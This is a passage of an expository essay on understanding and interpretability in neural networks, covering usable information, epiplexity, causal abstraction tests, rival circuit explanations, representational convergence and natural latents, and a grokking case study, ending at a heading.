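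A staircase light with a switch at each end shows how far the two can differ. The light (Y) is on when exactly one of the switches (X₁ and X₂) is up, which is written Y = X₁ XOR X₂. Suppose a separate fair coin flip sets each switch. Without seeing the switches, nobody can predict the light with better than 50% accuracy, a loss of 1 bit. The two switches together determine whether the light is on, so they carry 1 bit of Shannon information about it.

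Now suppose the observer can use only logistic predictors without interaction terms. Such a predictor computes a score, s = a + bx₁ + cx₂, and assigns probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) to the light being on.

| x₁ | x₂ | Light | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | off | a |
| 0 | 1 | on | a + c |
| 1 | 0 | on | a + b |
| 1 | 1 | off | a + b + c |

A good predictor would give low scores when the light is off and high scores when it is on. But the two "off" scores and the two "on" scores have the same sum, 2a + b + c, and so the same average, m. Because the loss curve bends upwards, the average loss is at least log₂(1 + eᵐ) for the "off" rows and log₂(1 + e⁻ᵐ) for the "on" rows. The mean of these two bounds is lowest when m = 0, where each is 1 bit. No choice of a, b and c therefore beats predicting 50% every time, and the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0.

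Adding an interaction term, dx₁x₂, lets the family express XOR. With a = −5, b = c = 10 and d = −20, the scores are −5, 5, 5 and −5, and the loss is about 0.01 bits. Scaling up these coefficients brings the loss as close to zero as we like, so the usable information is 1 bit.

A helper could also report whether the switches differ. The report adds no information beyond the positions of the switches, but it lets the simpler observer extract the whole bit. Xu and colleagues use decrypting a message as an example of how computation can create usable information even though it can't increase Shannon information.

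What researchers can read from a network also depends on the probe they use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation can contain a lot of information about something in a form that a given predictor can't use. A probe is a family of predictors, so the same limit applies to it. When linear probes failed to find black and white discs in Othello-GPT, the network could still have contained that information in a form those probes couldn't use.

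### Epiplexity

Usable information measures how much an observer's predictions improve, but not how much structure the observer had to learn. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of that structure, which they call *epiplexity*. It uses the same two-part description as before, but only allows programs that run within a time limit T. Among these, let P* be the program that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

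where |P| is the program's length, P(X) is the probability it gives to the data, and E stands for the average. The epiplexity S_T(X) is the length of P*. The other part, E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is the time-bounded entropy H_T(X), which is what still looks random to the observer. Coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either.

In their main experiment, Finzi and colleagues used rows of 64 cells, each on or off. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours, so eight bits specify the whole rule. They trained language models to predict the row after 48 steps from the starting row. Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's state, and the models learned this quickly. Under rule 30, they made no progress, as if the outcome were completely random. Under rule 54, their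 predictions improved slowly for a long time. Finzi and colleagues roughly estimated epiplexity from how far and how long the training loss fell. The estimate was high only for rule 54.

Computing 48 steps of rule 30 for 64 cells takes only 3,072 updates, which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second with a few lines of code. An observer with a modest time limit could therefore easily have used the short description. Finzi and colleagues searched only among neural networks, because nobody can search all programs, so their estimates depend on the type of network and how it is trained, as well as on the amount of computation.

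A second experiment with rule 54 supports this reading. One network predicted the final row directly, while another could work through the intermediate rows. With little computing power, the direct network did better. As its computing power increased, it acquired more structure, probably by learning to recognise shapes that move along the row and predict what happens when they collide. Above a certain level of computing power, the step-by-step network suddenly gave a much shorter total description, and the estimated epiplexity fell sharply. That network had probably learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly.

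A limited observer may therefore need concepts that a more powerful one can do without. Laplace's demon could apply the rule and ignore the moving shapes. But in the same experiment, epiplexity fell when a network seemed to find the true rule, so higher epiplexity doesn't always mean greater understanding.

The structure a network learns can still be useful for other tasks. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games written in two ways, with the final position either after the moves or before them. Putting the position first made the games harder to predict and raised the epiplexity. After further training, the networks that had seen the position first were no better at chess puzzles than the others, but they were better at judging which player was ahead. Finzi and colleagues warn that epiplexity measures the amount of structure, not whether it is relevant to any particular task.

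### How people and language models form categories

Sorting things into categories also saves space but loses detail. If we know only that an animal is a bird, we can expect it to have feathers and lay eggs, but we can't tell whether it is a robin or a penguin. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared how people and language models balance saving space against keeping detail. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories from three psychology studies of the 1970s, in which people had rated how typical each item was of its category. They examined the embeddings of these words, the lists of numbers that represent them, in more than 40 models with between 300 million and 72 billion parameters.

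The standard k-means algorithm sorted the embeddings into as many groups as there were human categories. The groups in each model's best layer matched the human categories at about 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. BERT-large, a relatively small model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60. The models matched people less well within categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, but for most models the correlation between such ratings and the similarity of the embeddings was below 0.2.

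To measure the trade itself, Shani and colleagues used

L = I(X;C) + β × distortion

I(X;C) is how much information an item's group gives about the item's identity. For eight words in two groups of four, it is 1 bit. With one group it is 0, and with eight groups it is 3. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its group, and β sets the weight of distortion in L. A low L means an efficient trade-off between compression and distortion. The models' groups had a lower L than the human categories for every number of groups tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models favour statistical compression, while people keep details that help them reason flexibly.

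The comparison gives the models' groups an advantage. K-means forms groups with small squared distances from their centres, and the distortion term measures those same distances. People didn't derive categories such as "furniture" from a model's embeddings, so human categories will tend to score worse on this measure whatever their merits. The formula also has no term for flexible reasoning, so the benefit of the extra detail is a hypothesis that the experiment didn't test.

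Shani and colleagues found no correlation between L and the models' scores on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects. They couldn't include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, whose embeddings aren't public. The finding that models and people organise typical and untypical examples differently is more secure than the claim that one of them compresses better. But a model whose embeddings don't reflect typicality might still answer as people do if asked about it.

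### Where compression goes wrong

Shortcuts can compress data very well. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 X-rays, half of them from patients with pneumonia. It uses a portable scanner for the sickest patients, and the scanner prints a mark in the corner of the image. A rule based on the mark takes 50 bits and is wrong 2% of the time, so a list of the diagnoses takes about 191 bits, 50 for the rule and 141 to correct its errors. A rule that recognises pneumonia in the lungs might take 5,000 bits and be wrong 1% of the time, for a total of about 5,081 bits. The shortcut gives the shorter description until there are about 82,000 X-rays.

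X-rays from hospitals that use their scanners differently would expose the shortcut much sooner than more X-rays from the same hospital, because the rule would then need many corrections. So the verdict depends on which data someone is trying to understand. Wilkenfeld accepts a similar consequence for a graph of 22 points, where a complicated curve fits more closely than a simple one. He says the complicated curve gives more understanding to someone who wants to understand only those points, but the simple one is better for understanding how they fit into the wider world.

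Compressing observations also may not reveal causes. The two pairs of equations for X, Y and Z assign the same probabilities to all the observations, so L(D|H) is the same for both. Compression can distinguish them only by the length of the equations, and a small difference in length may depend on the language used to write them. Xu and colleagues mention that several methods for discovering causes rely on effects usually being easier to predict from causes than causes are from effects. This tendency can be useful evidence, but it doesn't always hold.

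Including experiments in the data removes much of the problem. Suppose storms come on 20% of days, and a predictor assigns them an 80% chance whenever the barometer is low. If someone pushes the needle down on a day that stays dry, the predictor's loss is 2.3 bits, compared with 0.3 bits if it had ignored the needle. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of usable information for single cases, which would be −2 bits here. With enough days like this in the data, the best description has to distinguish whether a person or the weather moved the needle.

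Wilkenfeld doesn't require causal information for understanding in general. He thinks people can understand the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand mainly by knowing its effect, that it led to the First World War, rather than its causes. But he allows that a question may be specifically about causes. For a causal system, the useful information presumably includes the results of interventions. His account then gives the right verdicts, but they depend more on the choice of question than on compression.

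A weak observer creates the opposite problem. The logistic observer of the staircase light has the best summary its limits allow, which is "50%, whatever the switches do". If we judged it only by those limits, it would understand the light perfectly, just as LOOK-UP would understand falling objects. By the independent standard of Shannon information, it misses the entire bit that the switches carry about the light. For a system such as the economy, nobody knows the true probabilities, so we can only compare one observer with a stronger one.

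### What the measures leave to philosophy

The amount of usable information depends on the predictors, the data and the question, but not on who calculates it. A measure can therefore be relative to an observer without being relative to humans or a matter of taste. Model-relative accounts can use such a measure to describe the limits of different systems precisely.

The mathematics doesn't determine which predictors are available to a particular person or program. A student with pencil and paper can use more of them than one who has to work in her head. It is also unclear whether to count only the predictors a person can use now or also those she could learn to use. Someone who has always thought about the two switches separately may work out the rule after playing with them for a minute. If we count only the predictors she could already use, she didn't understand the light before that minute,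 but if we include those she could learn to use, she was already able to understand it.

Measuring compression in bits also cannot settle whether compression constitutes understanding or only usually accompanies it. Wilkenfeld defends the view that it constitutes understanding, but someone who thinks understanding requires conscious grasping can accept every calculation above and still deny that a short program understands anything.

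## Who chooses the variables of a causal explanation

The staircase light example used two switches and a lamp as its variables. An electrician might describe the same staircase light by the current in each wire, and a physicist by the motion of electrons. Someone had to choose the switches as variables before the usable information could be calculated. If different agents should choose different variables, a causal explanation could depend on the agent even though the causal facts don't.

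### One total, many effects

A variable like total cholesterol can cause trouble because setting it to a new value has no definite effect until someone specifies how to do it. Suppose total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, and that each unit of LDL adds 1 unit of heart disease risk while each unit of HDL removes 1 (the numbers are made up). If someone's total rises by 10 and all of the increase is LDL, the risk goes up by 10. If all of it is HDL, the risk goes down by 10, and a mixture gives something in between.

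Now suppose the only available intervention is a diet that raises LDL and HDL in the ratio 3 to 1. A rise of 10 units in total cholesterol then consists of 7.5 units of LDL and 2.5 of HDL, so the risk goes up by 5. For anyone limited to this diet, total cholesterol is a good variable, and each unit adds half a unit of risk.

But someone who can change only the diet can't discover what LDL and HDL do separately. If a and b are their effects on risk per unit, that person can learn only that 7.5a + 2.5b = 5. The true values, a = 1 and b = −1, fit this equation, but so do a = 0.5 and b = 0.5, which would make LDL and HDL equally harmful. Both pairs of values give the same predictions for every diet of this type, but different ones for a drug that raises HDL alone by 10. Under the false values the drug would add 5 units of risk, when it actually removes 10.

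Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, illustrate the same point with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, and only someone with a magnet can tell them apart. What an investigator can find out therefore depends on the interactions available, but not on whether the investigator is human, so a program that controls only the diet has the same limits as a doctor who controls only the diet.

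James Woodward, whose what-if questions are the basis of many ability accounts, has proposed criteria for choosing variables. Among other things, he favours variables that are well-defined targets for intervention and have unambiguous effects. It should be possible to set each variable independently of the others, and the relations between them should stay stable when background conditions change. Total cholesterol fails the first criterion for anyone who can change LDL and HDL separately. A model that includes LDL, HDL and their total fails the independence criterion, because nobody can change the total while holding both parts fixed. The figure of half a unit of risk is unstable, since it holds only while the diet keeps its 3 to 1 ratio. These criteria don't refer to human minds, but they depend on the assumption that the purpose is to explain what happens under interventions.

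### Variables for agents with goals

Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, argue that the right variables also depend on what an agent wants. They start from a method developed by Krzysztof Chalupka and colleagues, which groups detailed values into broader ones without reference to anyone's goals. The method groups two values of a cause if setting one rather than the other doesn't change the probability of any outcome. It groups two outcomes if they are equally probable under every setting of the cause.

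Kinney and Watson test it on invented figures for the effect of smoking on the age at which people die:

| Habit | Before 50 | 50 to 69 | 70 to 89 | 90 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 0.026 | 0.25 | 0.698 | 0.026 |
| Other brands | 0.024 | 0.25 | 0.702 | 0.024 |
| No smoking | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.948 | 0.001 |

The rule separates Marlboro from other brands because of differences of at most 0.004. It also groups death before 50 with death after 90, because the first and last numbers in each row are equal. Kinney and Watson find both results absurd.

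Their own method gives each combination of habit and age at death a utility, a number for how much the agent values it. It groups two outcomes only if the agent values them equally whatever the habit, so dying young and dying old stay separate. It groups two habits if both have the highest expected utility or if neither does. In their example, not smoking has an expected utility of about 1,947, Marlboro 1,772 and other brands 1,729, so the two kinds of smoking form a single group.

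Kinney and Watson also reanalysed records of winds and sea temperatures in the equatorial Pacific. Chalupka's method had found four wind patterns, including those that cause El Niño and La Niña, the warm and cold phases of the region's climate. They imagined an agent who strongly prefers temperatures near 26°C. For this agent, their method distinguished only one pattern, an extreme version of the westerly wind that leads to El Niño, and treated the rest as roughly the same.

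### What the world settles

Kinney and Watson consider the objection that their method makes the problem trivial because it only restates an agent's interests instead of revealing anything about the system. They answer that scientific discovery is also goal-directed. This is true, but it doesn't show that goals should shape the choice of variables as much as they do in this method. Since the method separates only the best options from the rest, it would put smoking Marlboros in the same group as drinking poison. An agent who couldn't give up smoking would need a finer grouping.

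There are also ways to fix the smoking example without using anyone's preferences. A rule that ignored differences below 0.01 would merge the brands, though someone would have to choose the threshold. The example oddly groups early and late deaths together because it has only one cause. If we added seat belts as a second cause, they would presumably affect deaths before 50 and deaths after 90 differently, which would separate the two.

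Someone who thinks that the world fixes the right variables can also argue that total cholesterol has no single effect, whatever an agent prefers, if LDL and HDL vary freely. Whether a grouping supports stable predictions is a fact about the target system, and an agent who ignores it will make mistakes.

Many groupings of variables support stable predictions, and the world doesn't determine which of them to use. Both analyses of the Pacific found the westerly wind. The agent's utilities determined which other winds to ignore, but they didn't create the westerly wind's effect on the sea. The choice of variables therefore depends on which interventions are available to the agent and which distinctions are worth making for it. Once someone has specified both, whether a set of variables is good enough depends on the target system, and the answer is the same for a person and a program.

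### Matching a simple model to a network

Researchers face the same choice when the target is a neural network. They can read and set every activation, so they already have a complete causal description, but it has far too many variables for anyone to follow. They want a simpler model that is still faithful to the network. Causal abstraction is a way to test for this, which the Stanford AI Lab explains with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The test has four steps:

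1. Write down a simple causal model. Here, the model first computes a partial sum, S = x + y, and then the total, S + z.
2. Choose a mapping that specifies which activations in the network stand for S, and for which value of S.
3. Pair each intervention on the simple model with a matching intervention on the network.
4. Check that the simple model and the network give the same output after each pair of interventions.

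If they always agree, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the network under that mapping.

In practice, researchers often use interchange interventions, which copy activations from one run of the network into another. Suppose they think a group of neurons holds S. They run the network on (4, 5, 6), where S is 9, and record those neurons' activations. Then they run it on (1, 2, 3) and overwrite the same neurons with the recorded activations. The simple model predicts 9 + 3 = 12 instead of the usual 6. If the network still outputs 6, the replacement made no difference. If it outputs 15, the neurons probably hold the whole total.

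An output of 12 supports the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because the result would also be 12 (1 + 11) if the neurons held y + z. The Stanford AI Lab uses (1, 3, 5) as the first input, which distinguishes the two hypotheses. A network that stores x + y should then output 9 + 5 = 14, and one that stores y + z should output 1 + 11 = 12. Researchers therefore repeat the test with many pairs of inputs. The share of cases in which the network gives the predicted output is its interchange intervention accuracy.

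A network may also spread one variable over several neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons, the first holding S + z and the second S − z. Neither holds S alone, but half their sum is S and half their difference is z. A researcher can convert the activations to these coordinates, swap S, and convert them back. The neurons hold 6 and 0 for the input (1, 2, 3), and 15 and 3 for (4, 5, 6). Replacing S = 3 with S = 9 from the second input, while keeping z = 3, gives 12 and 6. If the network's output is a copy of the first neuron, it is 12, as predicted.

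This network would score perfectly on every pair of inputs. But its first neuron already holds the total, and nothing after this layer uses the second neuron. The network never adds z to a stored partial sum after this point, although the test suggests it does. Even a simple mapping can therefore be misleading about when and where a network computes something.

### When every algorithm fits

More complicated mappings make the problem much worse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the mapping can be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task, at least for interventions that copy values from other runs. The theorem has five assumptions:

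1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of all finite strings of text.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so every layer preserves all the information about the input.
3. In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
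5. The network gives the right answers.

Sutter and colleagues consider these reasonable for modern networks, though they acknowledge that the second and third can fail.

Roughly, the theorem holds because such a mapping can contain the algorithm's output after every possible swap. By the second assumption, the activations identify the input, so when a researcher swaps a variable between two runs, the mapping can look up both inputs and what the algorithm would output after the swap. By the third assumption, some activations produce that output, and the mapping converts the swapped variables into those activations. This works equally well for an absurd algorithm, such as one that first checks whether x is prime and then adds the three numbers in an order that depends on the answer. The codebook used to find an Othello game in a ticking clock worked similarly.

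A theorem about what mappings exist doesn't show that researchers would find them, so Sutter and colleagues also trained some. In one task, a small network received four lists of numbers and had to output whether the first two matched if and only if the last two did. With linear mappings, which only form weighted sums of activations, the variables of two candidate algorithms were easy to find in the early layers but much harder in the third. This difference, which looked like evidence of where the network stores information, disappeared with a more powerful, nonlinear mapping, and the scores were nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex mapping still scored over 80% on an untrained network with random parameters.

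Every type of mapping scored only about 50% for one algorithm, which stores a copy of the first list as its intermediate variable. Further experiments suggested that the network contained the information but that the mapping was too small to use it. The theorem's claim about "any algorithm" therefore applies to unlimited mappings, and trained mappings can still fail.

The second task used language models. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the second sentence starts with the first or the second of the two names. Sutter and colleagues tested models from the Pythia family with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Only the two largest models learned the task. Yet nonlinear mappings aligned the algorithm with random, untrained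 versions of the models at 100% accuracy, and with the smaller trained models at lower accuracy.

These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes the network gives the right answers. An untrained model can't distinguish Juana from Kristi, so the mapping must have learned to distinguish them and then moved the model's output towards the right name. The score measured the combined performance of the mapping and the model, and most of that performance came from the mapping.

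### Many explanations of one small network

Rival explanations can arise even without complicated mappings. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, the rule that governs the staircase light. A system can compute XOR in several ways. It could check that at least one switch is up and that they aren't both up, or check separately for "first up, second down" and "second up, first down". The network was small enough for the researchers to search exhaustively for explanations instead of relying on the first one that worked.

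They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed. They found 85, and each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logical steps such as AND and OR, for a total of 45,543. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched each algorithm's steps under interchange interventions. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

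When Méloux and colleagues widened a network's hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical rules at once reduced the number, but the reduction levelled off after four rules. These are toy networks, and large language models might differ. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who thinks the problem goes away at scale should show why. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

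The totals are enormous partly because the tests are lenient. A circuit passes if it could compute XOR by itself, even if the whole network doesn't rely on it. Interchange interventions are stricter, but they still left dozens of possibilities.

Whether it matters that a network has several rival explanations depends on what someone wants from an explanation. If an engineer only wants to predict and control the network, any explanation that allows this may do. Méloux and colleagues compare the rival explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which make the same predictions. The comparison holds only if the explanations agree about every intervention. If two of them predict different results from changing the same neurons, perhaps to activations that no input produces, researchers can run the experiment and reject at least one. If no possible intervention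 distinguishes them, it is less clear that they are rivals.

### Restricting and testing the mapping

One remedy for arbitrary mappings is to allow only simple ones, and some evidence favors linear mappings. As the largest Pythia model learned to choose the right name, the linear mapping's score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, whereas the most complex mapping scored nearly 100% from the start. A useful mapping should score badly when there is nothing in the network to find, and the linear mapping came closer to this.

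But networks encode some information nonlinearly, and a linear mapping could miss it. The linear mapping also sometimes scored higher than the network's accuracy, which suggests that the mapping too had partly learned the task. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a mapping's accuracy against its complexity, and advise researchers to decide case by case. As with usable information, the result then depends on which family of functions is permitted, and researchers should state that family.

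Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Several of the XOR explanations were equally simple, and Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should reject a completely different explanation just because it needs one more neuron.

A second remedy is to test the mapping on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained the complex mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed, apparently because it had memorised facts about particular names. The earlier perfect scores came from new sentences that used familiar names, which is a strong reason to require tests like this one.

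Generalisation is still not enough, because a sufficiently powerful mapping could itself learn a general rule for choosing names and apply it to new ones, even if the network had not learned the rule. Researchers can check for this by repeating the test on a random network, as they do with probes. Passing both tests would be much better evidence, but the tests wouldn't have exposed the two-neuron adder, whose mapping is simple and works for all numbers.

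Researchers can also choose the mapping before training. The Stanford AI Lab describes a method that trains a network to give the right answers both on ordinary inputs and after interchange interventions, so that chosen neurons come to play the role of S. This meets Freeborn's demand that people settle the bridge principles in advance, but it does not help with a network that already exists.

### What a causal claim should state

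Joshi and colleagues think many disputes about explanations of networks arise because researchers don't say exactly what they are claiming. They ask researchers to state the quantity they want to know, the interventions that would reveal it, and the set of explanations they can't tell apart with their evidence. For the XOR network, the third requirement means reporting a family of explanations instead of a single algorithm.

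They also distinguish three levels of causal question, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Suppose that a language model refuses some harmful requests:

- *Association:* do certain activations predict refusal? A probe can answer this.
- *Intervention:* does changing those activations change how often the model refuses? Researchers can answer this by changing them on many prompts.
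- *Counterfactual:* on one particular occasion when someone tricked the model into helping, would different activations have made it refuse?

Evidence at one level doesn't by itself support a claim at a higher level. If changing some activations makes a model refuse, those activations can control refusal, but other parts of the model may be able to as well. The experiment also doesn't show that refusal normally depends on those activations. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. That figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", so it is better evidence of unclear language than of false results.

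The third level may be less of an obstacle for networks than for people. A doctor can't go back and give yesterday's patient a different drug, but a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt, with the same random choices, and change only the activations in question. This makes it easy to check a claim like "The model would have refused if these 50 activations had been different." To check "The model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful", the researcher also needs a mapping from activations to recognising harm, and all the earlier difficulties apply to that mapping.

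How precisely researchers need to identify a variable also depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model's behaviour may only require finding a group of related concepts, while correcting a single fact requires separating it from everything else. Someone steering a model is like the doctor who has only the diet and can manage with total cholesterol, and someone correcting a fact is like the doctor with the drug, who has to distinguish LDL from HDL.

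## Whether people and networks arrive at the same concepts and methods

People and neural networks may need different variables, because they learn from different data, have different limits and act on the world in different ways. But they are learning about the same world, so they might still end up with the same concepts.

If people and networks arrive at the same concepts and methods, human-relative and model-relative accounts will usually agree in practice. A network that understands falling objects in its own terms will have gravity and time among those terms, so it will also satisfy someone who requires human concepts. The accounts can disagree when a network's concepts differ from ours. The program that worked with q, the time multiplied by the square root of gravity, understands falling objects on the model-relative account but not on the human-relative one.

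### The platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners who see only the shadows of things on a cave wall. On this view, a photograph of a lighthouse and a sentence describing it are like two shadows of the same object, so a network trained on photographs and one trained on text should come to represent the world in similar ways.

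It is no use comparing the networks' activations number by number, because the lists have different lengths and no common order. Huh and colleagues compare neighbours instead. They take many pictures with captions and find, for each picture, the k other pictures that the vision model represents most similarly. They do the same for its caption in the language model. If N₁(i) and N₂(i) are the two sets of neighbours for item i, then

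score = the average over all items of |N₁(i) ∩ N₂(i)| / k

With k = 10, a lighthouse scores 0.3 if three of the same items appear in both sets.

Among 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks had representations more similar to each other than weaker models did, as measured by comparing each input's nearest neighbours. Language models that predicted text better were also more similar to vision models on this measure, and more detailed captions increased the similarity further.

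The scores for vision and language models reached only 0.16, meaning the models shared fewer than two in ten nearest neighbours. That is still far above chance, since two unrelated models would score about 0.01 (10/1,023) on 1,024 pictures and captions. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap between the models is noise or a real difference.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives several reasons to expect networks to converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for only a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. The paper also notes that researchers often try to make systems that resemble people and run them on similar hardware. Networks could then become alike because their developers made similar choices, even if many other good representations were possible.

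### Allowing for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that similarity scores can rise with a network's size even if nothing is converging. For a fixed set of items, some measures give higher scores by chance when each item's representation is a longer list of numbers. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. For networks with 40 and 24 layers, that is the highest of 960 scores, which can be high by chance.

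Their correction is to shuffle the captions, so that pictures no longer go with their own captions, and repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. They do this many times and find a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1,

corrected score = (raw score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the raw score is below the threshold. A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14.

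Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Centred kernel alignment, a common measure, compares the similarities among all the items at once. Its correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. As capability rose, the models became more alike in which items they placed close together, but not in how close they placed them. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on local neighbourhoods.

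Researchers still dispute whether the overall arrangement converges. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that correcting a maximum taken over layers can itself remove the trend, so they consider global convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. For instance, a list of neighbours ignores exact distances, so different results from two measures may not reflect a difference between local and global structure.

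Shared neighbourhoods are the best-supported part of the hypothesis, but these experiments compare networks with each other, not with people. Huh and colleagues do report that the distances between colours in language models closely resemble the differences people see. But in the study by Shani and colleagues, models matched people's broad categories much better than they matched people's sense of which members are typical.

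### What similarity leaves out

Two systems could agree perfectly about neighbours and disagree about causes. Huh and colleagues analyse an idealised world in which pictures and text each record every event, and some networks learn to represent two events, a and b, as similar to the extent that

PMI(a, b) = log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

is high. PMI, or pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often the events occur together than they would by chance. Suppose that storms come on 20% of days, the barometer is low on 20% of days, and both happen on 16%. The PMI is log₂(0.16/0.04), or 2. It stays the same if we swap the storm and the barometer, and it would be the same in a world where low needles caused storms. A network that expects a storm when someone pushes the needle down and a network that doesn't can therefore have identical similarities.

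Systems can also agree about causes without having the same neighbours. An object falls 3.24 metres in 2 seconds on the Moon and in about 0.81 seconds on Earth. The program that works with q represents both falls by the same number, 2.55. EQUATION keeps time and gravity separate, so it represents the two falls differently. A comparison of neighbours would therefore rate the two programs as less similar, even though they give the same answer for every combination of time and gravity.

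*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a further difficulty, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. If every cow in a network's training pictures stands on grass, an internal state that responds to those pictures might represent cows, grass or cows on grass. Another network trained on the same pictures could place similar sets of pictures near each other and have the same ambiguity. The paper suggests looking at what tasks an AI system uses its representations for. For representations of a causal system, an obvious task is predicting the results of interventions.

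*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the platonic conclusion. It objects that the probability distribution over events in the world is not a representation, so representations could not converge to it. Huh and colleagues could answer that networks converge on a representation *of* that distribution. But they would then have to say which one, since the same probabilities can be represented in many ways. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), researchers have not reached a consensus on this.

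### Wentworth's argument from distance

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gives a different reason to expect convergence. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same high-level concepts, because only a few facts about any part of the world matter far away from it. For example, knowing the exact position of a gas molecule on the left of a container is almost no help in predicting the right side a minute later, because collisions soon scramble the details, but knowing the temperature on the left still helps. Any mind that wants to predict distant parts of the world therefore has a reason to keep track of temperature.

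Wentworth and David Lorell state a more exact version in *Natural Latents* (2025). Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world. A variable Λ is an exact *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

1. Either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).
2. Once we know Λ, neither part tells us anything more about the other.

For example, suppose that a coin comes up heads either 40% or 60% of the time, and that X₁ and X₂ are two separate runs of 1,000 flips. Either run reveals which kind of coin it is, with less than a one-in-a-billion chance of error. Once we know the kind, one run doesn't help predict the other. The kind of coin is therefore very nearly a natural latent. The order of heads and tails in the first run is not, because the second run doesn't reveal it. If each run had only one flip, there would be no natural latent, because a single flip reveals too little about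 the kind of coin.

These conditions guarantee that one mind's variables can be translated into another's. Suppose that a person and a network agree about the probabilities of everything in X₁ and X₂. The person's variable, M, meets the second condition, so X₁ and X₂ are independent given M. The network's variable, R, meets the first, so it can be calculated from either X₁ or X₂. Given M, anything calculated from X₁ is independent of anything calculated from X₂, so R must be independent of itself. This is possible only if R has a single value given M, which means that M determines R. If both variables meet both conditions, each determines the other.

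The proof is simple, but it relies on strong assumptions. Interesting natural latents are usually only approximate. A network with different sensors from a person's may not observe the same X₁ and X₂, and one with limited computing power may assign different probabilities than a person would. The conditions also concern only what we can infer about one part of the world from another, so two minds could share a natural latent and still disagree about what would happen if someone changed it.

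### Adding on a circle

Researchers can compare methods more directly in very small networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network to add modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 50 + 80 gives 17. Clocks add hours modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

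The network saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right as well. By then it had learned this method for adding a and b:

1. Represent each number as a point on a circle. The point for a is (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number.
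2. Combine the points by the rule cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and a similar rule for the sine. This adds the two angles.
3. For each possible answer c, compute cos w(a + b − c), which is greatest when c is correct.
4. Do the same on several circles with different values of k, add up the results and choose the c with the highest total.

The network used five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With only one circle, a small error could make a wrong answer score highest. For k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. If all five circles count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and that wrong answer scores about 1.4.

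Nanda and colleagues tested the explanation by intervening on the network. Removing the five frequencies that correspond to these circles reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies improved it slightly. These results are strong evidence that the network relies on the circles. Anyone who remembers some trigonometry can follow the method, though hardly anyone would think of adding this way.

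### Clocks and pizzas

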